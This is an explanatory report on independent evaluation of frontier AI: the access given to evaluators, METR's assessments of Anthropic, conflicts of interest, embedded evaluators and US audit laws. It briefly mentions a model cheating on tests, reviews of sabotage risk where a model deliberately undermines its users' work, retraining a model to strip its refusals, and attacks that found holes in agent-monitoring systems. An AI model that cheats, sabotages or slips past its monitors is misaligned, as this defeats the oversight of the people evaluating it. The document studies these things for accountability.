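State institutes and private evaluators both need a developer's permission to test a closed model before release, and the terms of that permission limit what they can find out. In September 2026, METR published a short assessment of how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research and disclosed the terms of its access (METR, 2026). Anthropic did not pay METR. It supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and it let METR query the model for ten business days with the written reasoning visible. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text.

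An outside evaluator needs access to the system, enough time and computing power, freedom to choose methods and publish results, and no financial or personal ties to the developer. Having one of these doesn't guarantee the others. METR was not paid for this work, but most of its evidence came from Anthropic, it had two working weeks for its own tests, and it shared control of the text.

### What each level of access can show

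Most outsiders can only send a system questions and read its answers, which researchers call black-box access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argued that auditors also need to see a model's internal workings and information about how the developer built it. More access lets an evaluator support different claims:

| Access | What the evaluator can do | Claim it can support |
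|---|---|---|
| Public queries | Use the product as a customer would | The system has done a certain thing at least once |
| Extended queries | Test before release, see the reasoning, switch off some safeguards | The model succeeds or fails at certain tasks, given a stated amount of effort |
| Model internals | Inspect the model's calculations and retrain it | What the model could do if someone removed its safeguards |
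| Company records and staff | Read training records and incident reports, and interview employees | How the company uses the model and whether it follows its own safety rules |

Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. A member of the public can't tell whether the model lacks the information, was trained to refuse, or never received the question because a separate filter stopped it. An evaluator can rule out the filter by testing the model without it. To find out whether the model has the information, the evaluator may have to retrain it until it stops refusing.

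European regulators have considered access this deep. The EU's AI Act mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A draft rule would clarify that this covers model weights, the computers that host the model, and every level of access a company gives its own employees. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, welcomed the draft because queries alone can't reveal some of the most serious risks.

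An evaluator who has a model's weights still can't see what happens inside the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it, for example when the company uses it in its own research. They want auditors to see records of computing use and safety decisions, and to interview staff.

Deep access also creates more opportunities for theft. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, compares types of access with their security risks and calls for a shared set of access tiers (RUSI, 2026). Google supported the project. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on the company's premises, or having an AI system summarise it for them.

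Evaluators also have information to keep private, though discussions of secure access usually focus more on protecting the company. When evaluators query a model on a company's servers, the company may be able to read their questions, train on them, or work out what the evaluators suspect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that without enough privacy for evaluators, it is hard to fully trust their independence or their results.

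### Time, computing power and the right to publish

An evaluator with good access can still lack the time to reach a useful conclusion. Apollo Research hoped that evaluators would one day be able to say that a bad outcome is less likely than 1 in 10,000. If a model never fails in *n* independent trials, an evaluator can rule out a failure rate of *p* with 95% confidence once

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05.

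For *p* = 0.0001, that takes about 30,000 trials, or 3,000 a day for ten business days. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average price of $1.84 per run, the trials would cost about $55,000. The trial count assumes that the model behaves in the test as it does in ordinary use.

AI companies often control how many tokens an outside evaluator can use. METR says that donations fund it, but that AI companies give it model access and free tokens for its evaluations. Free tokens let a non-profit do work it couldn't otherwise afford, but the company supplying them can limit the size of a test without objecting to its design.

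Terms for publication vary widely, even between the same two organisations. METR thanked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* for allowing more editorial independence than in its earlier work with companies. But a later METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), disclosed that Anthropic could veto or redact it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. The veto still matters, because if a company blocks unfavourable reviews and the evaluator can't tell anyone, the public sees only the favourable ones.

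METR had better terms in November 2026, after Anthropic had begun giving it access close to an employee's. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. However, METR could publish its main conclusions freely, disclose that there were redactions, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore knew what kind of evidence was missing, but they had to trust METR's interpretation of it.

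Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* why a young science needs transparent evidence. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, so an evaluator has to judge a company's claim without an agreed standard to check it against. Other researchers can improve on that judgment only if they see the evidence behind it.

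### The AI Evaluator Forum and its standard

Evaluators who negotiate alone have little leverage over these terms. The AI Evaluator Forum is an attempt to agree on them in advance. Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI systems, founded the Forum and chairs it. By November 2026 the Forum had twelve member organisations, including METR, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and Guidelight, which works on AI standards.

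On 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, the Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations. Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, was its lead author. Its section on independence contains three main conditions:

- **No control by the developer (2.2).** The company whose system is under test must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
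- **A published policy (2.3).** The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy that covers its independent evaluations.
- **Disclosure for each evaluation (2.4).** The evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts. The checklist asks, for example, whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

The standard relies heavily on disclosure, so its value depends on what evaluators disclose. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* is unusually specific. In 2025, 32% of Transluce's revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions. The companies gave nothing. Transluce had done no paid evaluations by November 2026, but the policy allows them if Transluce discloses the payment. The policy also bars people from evaluating a developer they work for or have a significant financial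 interest in, directly or through a spouse or dependent.

The Forum went further in September 2026, when several AI company leaders called for embedded evaluators. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The number has since passed 200. The letter has five conditions, and each leaves something to negotiate:

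| Condition | What the letter asks for | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Evaluators have full editorial control. AI companies don't own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no payment depends on the findings | Whether companies may pay a fixed fee |
| Different viewpoints | Companies embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements | Who selects the organisations |
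| Transparency | Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redactions are temporary and protect only specified interests | How long redactions last |
| No retaliation | Evaluators have protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that survives unflattering findings | Whether the company must invite them back |
| Access | Evaluators see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments see, except customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data | What happens if the company's own assessors see too little |

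The access condition requires far more than the Frontier Model Forum advises, which is that developers share only the minimum information necessary. The redaction condition is weaker than it looks, because it lets companies protect "intellectual property", among other interests. Anthropic said its November redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. Much of that information would probably count as intellectual property, so a company could meet this condition and still withhold the most informative evidence for a time.

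### Ties to companies, donors and a movement

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of the Forum's members lack the independence they claim. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a charity linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The movement's donors have funded much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI.

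Bak-Coleman applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable person outside METR would trust an assessment materially less after reading the full details of a conflict. In Bak-Coleman's comparison, people would certainly worry if oil investors' charities funded the inspectors of oil companies. The comparison works well as an argument about public trust, which is how Bak-Coleman mainly intends it.

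A chart of donations and past jobs is better evidence that ties exist than that they have changed any findings. METR's report on cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reflected badly on OpenAI. An evaluator could publish criticism like this and still be too gentle on a question with more money at stake, such as whether a company should delay a release. The chart can't show whether this has happened.

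*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that the effective altruism connection has also drawn separate attacks. Shared beliefs and financial interests could bias an evaluator in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out. Someone who already expects catastrophe may read ambiguous evidence as alarming, while someone whose donor owns AI shares may prefer a reassuring reading. Having evaluators with different starting beliefs examine the same evidence would help, as the letter's condition on viewpoints suggests.

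After the first post, people involved in the Forum pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) then looked for gaps in the standard.

The clearest gap in the checklist concerns employment. It asks whether staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a competitor, so someone who left last month or has a job offer can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman found that a contributor to METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, had recently left OpenAI, and the report's checklist didn't show it. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR apparently told readers more than the checklist question required, but a less careful evaluator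 could answer the question correctly without disclosing such ties.

AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts arguably covers recent jobs, consulting and offers. A specific question about them would be much better, because people are poor judges of their own conflicts. Adding one would take almost no effort, and it wouldn't exclude former company staff, who have much of the expertise.

The rule on control has a narrower gap, since it covers only control by the company under test. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, as an embedded assessor. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still owns a stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but doesn't bar Goodfire from assessing Anthropic's rivals. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Still, the rule should also cover control by the developer's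 competitors, who can gain from a harsh assessment.

Family ties raise a similar problem. AEF-1 mentions shares held by a spouse or dependent, but Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator whose sister holds the shares and whose father invested in the company and funds the evaluator. No specific question in the checklist covers these relationships.

Donors' financial stakes in AI companies are harder to deal with. Transluce discloses more about its funding than most, but its policy defines a "developer employee" as someone who worked for the developer when they donated. This excludes outside investors and former employees who kept their shares, so people with a stake in AI companies could have provided more than 38% of Transluce's 2025 revenue. Requiring large donors to declare such stakes would fix the disclosure problem. Refusing their money would be much more costly, and for many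 evaluators the obvious replacement is fees from the companies they test.

An evaluator who needs access to a company's next model has a reason to be gentle with the current one, even without shares, a job offer or a fee, and disclosure rules can't remove that reason. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who own equity in the company, but Anthropic still chooses who gets access. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now select them. This addresses the cause more directly than adding conflict-of-interest rules would, provided that the company can't refuse the evaluator it gets.

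### Testing without permission

Some evaluators avoid this dependence by testing systems without an invitation from the company. In the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Shayne Longpre, an AI researcher, classes invited testers such as UK AISI and OpenAI's red-teaming network as "second party", while third parties include any user, journalist or researcher who finds a flaw. Third parties are the most independent, and doctors and lawyers among them may notice problems that AI specialists miss. But they usually have the least access, and they may break a company's terms of use by trying to make its product misbehave.

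Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" for these researchers in 2024. Companies would promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and report flaws responsibly. They would also protect such researchers from losing their accounts, since a promise not to sue is little help to someone whose account the company closes halfway through a study. For example, companies could let universities or non-profits decide who qualifies for this protection.

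Experts at a workshop held by Stanford, MIT and Princeton also called for legal protection, according to CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton. Brundage and colleagues support targeted safe harbors, but only for people who follow established good practice, and without creating a gap in legal liability. Requiring good practice is sensible, since a blanket promise could also protect an attacker who claims to be doing research. But it gives power to whoever defines good practice, and a definition that suits professional auditors could exclude a journalist.

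The access companies promised in autumn 2026 was mainly for organisations they had chosen. This doesn't protect uninvited researchers, and the Forum's letter asks companies to give independent researchers broader access as well. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that affect people most and protect companies more than the public. Uninvited testers help guard against that because no company sets their agenda.

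### Grading the assurance

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent, but it doesn't grade how much confidence the result deserves. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to do this. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's claims and examine the whole company.

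Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier AI developers. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon, which involves more access to private information and less reliance on the company's own statements. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 would probably rank low on this scale, since it rested mainly on information from Anthropic. Readers could see this immediately if a grade appeared next to the summary.

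The proposal is also stricter than AEF-1 on some of the points that Bak-Coleman later raised. It includes cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction, and standard contract terms to prevent companies from seeking out a lenient auditor. Stosz, the Forum's lead author, worked on both documents and so evidently knew of stronger rules than those in the Forum's minimum standard. Several other contributors work for organisations that could sell or perform such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and AVERI. They know the practical problems well, but they would benefit from a larger market for audits.

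Under the proposal, an audit would expire when its assumptions stop being true, for example after a company changes its model. This suits AI better than an annual certificate because a finding can become misleading within days. The hardest problem is a company that deceives its auditors. Only AAL-4 would let auditors rule out serious deception, and Brundage and colleagues think neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

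## What happened when AI companies let evaluators inside?

Before autumn 2026, outsiders who tested a new model usually saw very little of the company that made it. In a typical case, METR had ten business days of access for its September review of Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic could edit the draft. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company released the model on 1 September both as Mythos 5.1 and as Fable 5.1, a version for general use with extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

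OpenAI's terms had been stricter. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model from late 2025. METR judged the model to be low-risk, partly because OpenAI had made no risk-critical changes to the model's architecture or training incentives, a fact that an outsider can learn only from the developer. METR's own estimate of the model's 50% time horizon was much less precise, at 2 hours 42 minutes with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

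Companies then cite these tests in their own documents. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, an earlier model, was well below the company's human engineers at AI research, and added that METR's testing "was consistent with this conclusion". Citing the result this way is fair, but a short test can be consistent with several other conclusions.

### From the September pledges to the November agreements

In the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators. Axios reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed his call for a slowdown, though this did not commit them to admitting evaluators. Companies including Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

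The first agreement, between Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture, came on 18 September. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), access comparable to an employee's should let evaluators watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to staff directly. They can then check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards.

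Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, an average of $200 million a year. By comparison, METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, a large sum for a non-profit evaluator.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluations. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Anthropic announced this arrangement, it said pooled or government money would be better but that neither existed yet. Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and it earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. A finding that Claude is unsafe could therefore hurt Accenture's other work as well as this contract. But a large consultancy can survive the loss of one client more easily than a small evaluator can.

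A month later Anthropic set out criteria for its evaluators, who should have expertise in testing frontier models and should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture's heavy use of Claude Code looks like at least some operational dependence.

Anthropic published those criteria on 15 October, when it announced that it had begun giving a six-person METR team access similar to an employee's. The team received company computers and office space and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, 2026). Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis. It can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

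Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and had begun talks with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests may be the hardest of these to provide, because if an evaluator interviews an engineer in October 2026, someone else can't repeat that interview the following year.

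OpenAI had let outsiders in for a narrower job over the summer. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, spent three weeks attacking the software OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. In November OpenAI went further and made agreements with four assessors, including Goodfire, in which Anthropic had invested.

The agreements with METR and Accenture differ most in who pays and in what the evaluator may publish:

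| | Access | Payment | Right to publish | Right to redact | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Mythos 5.1 | Queries to the model, benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview | None | METR approved the final text | Anthropic could edit the draft | Ten business days |
| METR's study of AI research at Anthropic | Internal data and about 15 interviews | None, but free tokens | METR could publish its main conclusions | Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could disclose that it had | Eleven weeks |
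| METR's embedded team | Internal tools and systems | METR relies on donations | METR publishes its results, with no veto | Anthropic can require some redactions | Began in October 2026 |
| Accenture | Comparable to an employee's | Anthropic pays | Not settled in September | Not settled in September | Five-year investment plan |

When Anthropic announced the Accenture agreement, it acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Terms could therefore differ even between two projects by the same evaluator in the same month. On 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced the embedded team, METR published the review of Anthropic's misalignment risks that the company had had the right to veto.

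METR has published less about other developers than about Anthropic. It has worked with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, and these companies have supplied access and tokens. But METR's list of updates from October 2025 to early November 2026 has seven entries on reviews or tests of Anthropic's models, reports or systems, three on OpenAI's, and none devoted to Google DeepMind, Meta or Amazon. Google and Meta took part in METR's joint Frontier Risk Report in early 2026. The list covers only one evaluator, and companies also work with others, including government institutes. Still, it suggests that outsiders know far more about risk at the company that volunteers most often, which isn't necessarily the company with the greatest risk.

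### METR's report on AI research at Anthropic

The most substantial product of this new access was METR's study of how much AI was speeding up AI research and development at Anthropic, which appeared on 5 November 2026. This speedup matters for safety because a company whose models help build better models could advance faster than anyone can test the results.

METR's work took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR saw data on training compute, headcount, AI use, and benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released. It also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, which can be long before the public hears of it. Anthropic announced the embedded team after nine of the eleven weeks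 had passed, so the report is only weak evidence of what full employee-like access can achieve. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could also decline individual requests.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

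The published evidence for the acceleration comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR's main estimate was that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval understates the real uncertainty. It covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across tasks, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated.

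Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier progress was understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Understating earlier progress would inflate the estimate, which is the current rate of progress divided by the earlier rate. Suppose the index now rises by 19 points a year. The acceleration is 1.9 if the earlier rate was 10 points a year, but 1.4 if it was 13.5.

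METR then asked how much of the speed-up came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, the other factors alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times the original pace, and AI added the remaining 0.8. METR called the 80% estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the share.

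The interviews help explain how AI might have this effect. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, a researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for computers to run them, and many of the extra experiments will fail.

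METR found that AI by itself was not yet making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life". METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Much of this detail did not reach the public. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention the range or the restriction to well-specified tasks.

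### What readers can infer from a redacted report

The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says the redactions removed most of its most informative evidence.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made them harder to check. McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This argument is stronger here than for most evaluations, because a report on what speeds up AI research could help others speed it up, including companies that take fewer precautions. But the argument only justifies keeping the details from competitors, not from a second evaluator bound by the same confidentiality rules.

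Readers can check part of the public case. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that including unreleased models makes it difficult to argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Someone could make that argument from the released models alone. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.) Data from the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. No amount of testing public models could have supplied this information.

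Mowshowitz also thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be right about the direction, but the hidden evidence can't have settled the size of the effect. METR's different analyses of the index gave 1.1 to 2.9, and after seeing everything, its staff still considered anything from about 1.3 to 3 unsurprising. The first range comes from varying the analysis and the second is a judgment, so they are different kinds of estimate. Even so, months of privileged access seem to have made a slow pace less plausible without narrowing the range much.

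According to METR, much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. A different team might therefore have read the same documents differently. If a second evaluator with equal access had independently reached a similar figure, readers would have had a much better reason to believe it, even without seeing the documents.

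It is also hard to guess which way Anthropic's interests would have biased the result. A high figure would support the company's public position, since Amodei had already been warning that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and it might impress investors. But Anthropic also had a reason to prefer a low figure, because a high one could mean it had crossed a line in its own safety policy.

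Anthropic's control showed most clearly when it dropped part of the planned evaluation. METR was going to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic cancelled this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Redaction rules don't help in such a case because there is no finding to redact. METR was free to report the cancellation, and also that one of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

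Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full material. This would let others check METR's reading, although legislators would need expert help to interpret the evidence, and the experts who had already seen it disagreed about it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts.

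OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

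It isn't clear from the public record which account is right, and both could be partly true. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator could still pass on information that the company had not cleared. A company could also enforce a genuine confidentiality rule more harshly against people whose disclosures were inconvenient. To settle the question, one would need to see the messages, the policies in force at the time, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches.

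Whoever was right, if other employees can't tell which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired, the cautious ones will say less, and the evaluator may never learn what it missed. METR's November report drew on about 15 interviews, so a few guarded answers could have changed it considerably. A written agreement could reduce this by listing what employees may tell an evaluator without asking first. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators, and the employees who talk to them have at least as much to lose from retaliation.

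### Do outside evaluations change what companies do?

Giving evaluators more access to a company is useful only if someone acts on what they find. In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its current models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR reviews whether the evidence supports that argument. These reviews are a good place to look for signs that someone acted on the findings, because they go back to 2025 and often cover successive versions of the same argument.

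The earliest of these reviews, from October 2025, covered the risk of sabotage, in which a model deliberately undermines the work its users give it. METR (2025) saw drafts of Anthropic's report with and without redactions, asked for more evidence, and found the redactions justified on balance. Both the report and METR's review went through several revisions as a result. In March 2026, METR (2026) again worked from an unredacted report, this time on Claude Opus 4.6.

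METR was much more critical in May. In its February risk report, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its own staff with too few respondents and answer options. It had also counted a missing response as negative. In a survey of 20 people, for example, that mistake could change the result by five percentage points.

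METR also found a gap in the argument itself. Anthropic had focused on full automation of research, but AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it replaced the researchers. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

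An evaluator that only approved or rejected the conclusion would have approved it, and readers would not have learned that the reasoning was weak. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines they had discussed, so the review seems to have affected what Anthropic wrote. It could not have affected the decision to release Opus 4.6, because the model was already in use.

In that case, the main obstacle was evidence left out of the report rather than redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on specific redactions, but that the report relied substantially on evidence that was never public, such as internal tests and monitoring. METR did not review whether leaving this material out was appropriate.

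In the next review, METR read both the public and confidential versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less definite in the confidential version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

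METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a separate post, which Mowshowitz quotes. Anthropic seemed to Cotra to have already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", based on that policy and METR's report.

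METR published this review on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it assessed. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old pace, it made as much progress in that time as it used to make in more than seven months. A warning this late can correct the record and improve the next report, but the company has already made its decisions about the models concerned.

Tests of internal security have had more direct effects. In March 2026, a METR employee finished three weeks of attacks on some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and reported several new vulnerabilities. The similar exercise at OpenAI also found vulnerabilities in the system that existed on or before 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, though METR has not verified the fixes. These changes are modest, but engineers can fix a specific vulnerability without anyone having to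 agree on how dangerous the model is. METR's earlier recommendations on the tests for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss were similarly specific, and METR published an account of what OpenAI did in response.

It is much harder to find out whether an outside evaluator has ever delayed or stopped a release. A company that postponed a launch after a private warning might give another reason or none, and one that had already planned to wait could credit the evaluator. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the company intended before it saw the findings. An embedded evaluator could write down the planned release date and safeguards at the start of a review, then compare them with what the company did. This would take little work, and after a few releases it would provide better evidence of influence than a company's statement that it values outside advice.

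## Can law create demand for good evaluation and standards for evaluators?

METR and Accenture can evaluate Anthropic from the inside because Anthropic invited them. A law can require developers to undergo outside evaluation even if they wouldn't invite it, and can also decide who counts as a qualified evaluator. Without standards for evaluators, a developer can meet the requirement by hiring the least demanding one it can find. Even with standards, qualified evaluators may have no customers if evaluation is voluntary.

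Much recent American legislation relies on independent verification organizations (IVOs), bodies that a government licenses or designates to check whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, survey these laws and bills and the design problems they leave open. The main measures combine the two levers differently:

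| Measure | Must developers get an outside evaluation? | Who decides which evaluators qualify? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | Nobody in advance, though the law sets conditions | Law since July 2026 |
| California SB 813 | No | A state agency | Signed 9 September 2026 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | No | A state department, for up to five IVOs | Law; pilot runs from October 2027 to March 2031 |
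| Federal FRONTIER Act | Yes, very large frontier developers | A new Commerce Department official | Bill, introduced July 2026 |
| Executive Order 14409 | No, access is voluntary | Government agencies do the testing | Issued June 2026 |
| White House Accord | No, companies make a pledge | Nobody | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | They must evaluate, but not necessarily through outsiders | No licensing scheme | In force |

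### Illinois and the duty to hire an auditor

Three American states (California, New York and Illinois) have laws on frontier AI developers, but only Illinois requires outside audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large AI developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The rule covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act, plus other material it reasonably needs. The developer may require the auditor to read this material on company premises and may restrict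 note-taking.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must describe and justify the redactions where it can do so safely. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency are also entitled only to a redacted copy, so they may see no more than the public does of a finding that the developer calls a trade secret.

The audit checks whether the company complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks. The company writes its own framework, which explains how it defines dangerous capabilities, tests for them and decides whether to release a model. An auditor could therefore discover that a company had skipped a test it promised to run, but has no clear duty to find out whether the test measured anything useful. The framework must cover the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but the Act sets no minimum amount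 of outside testing. Illinois has created more demand for auditors than for evaluators of models. Still, the Act requires developers to follow frameworks that might otherwise not be binding.

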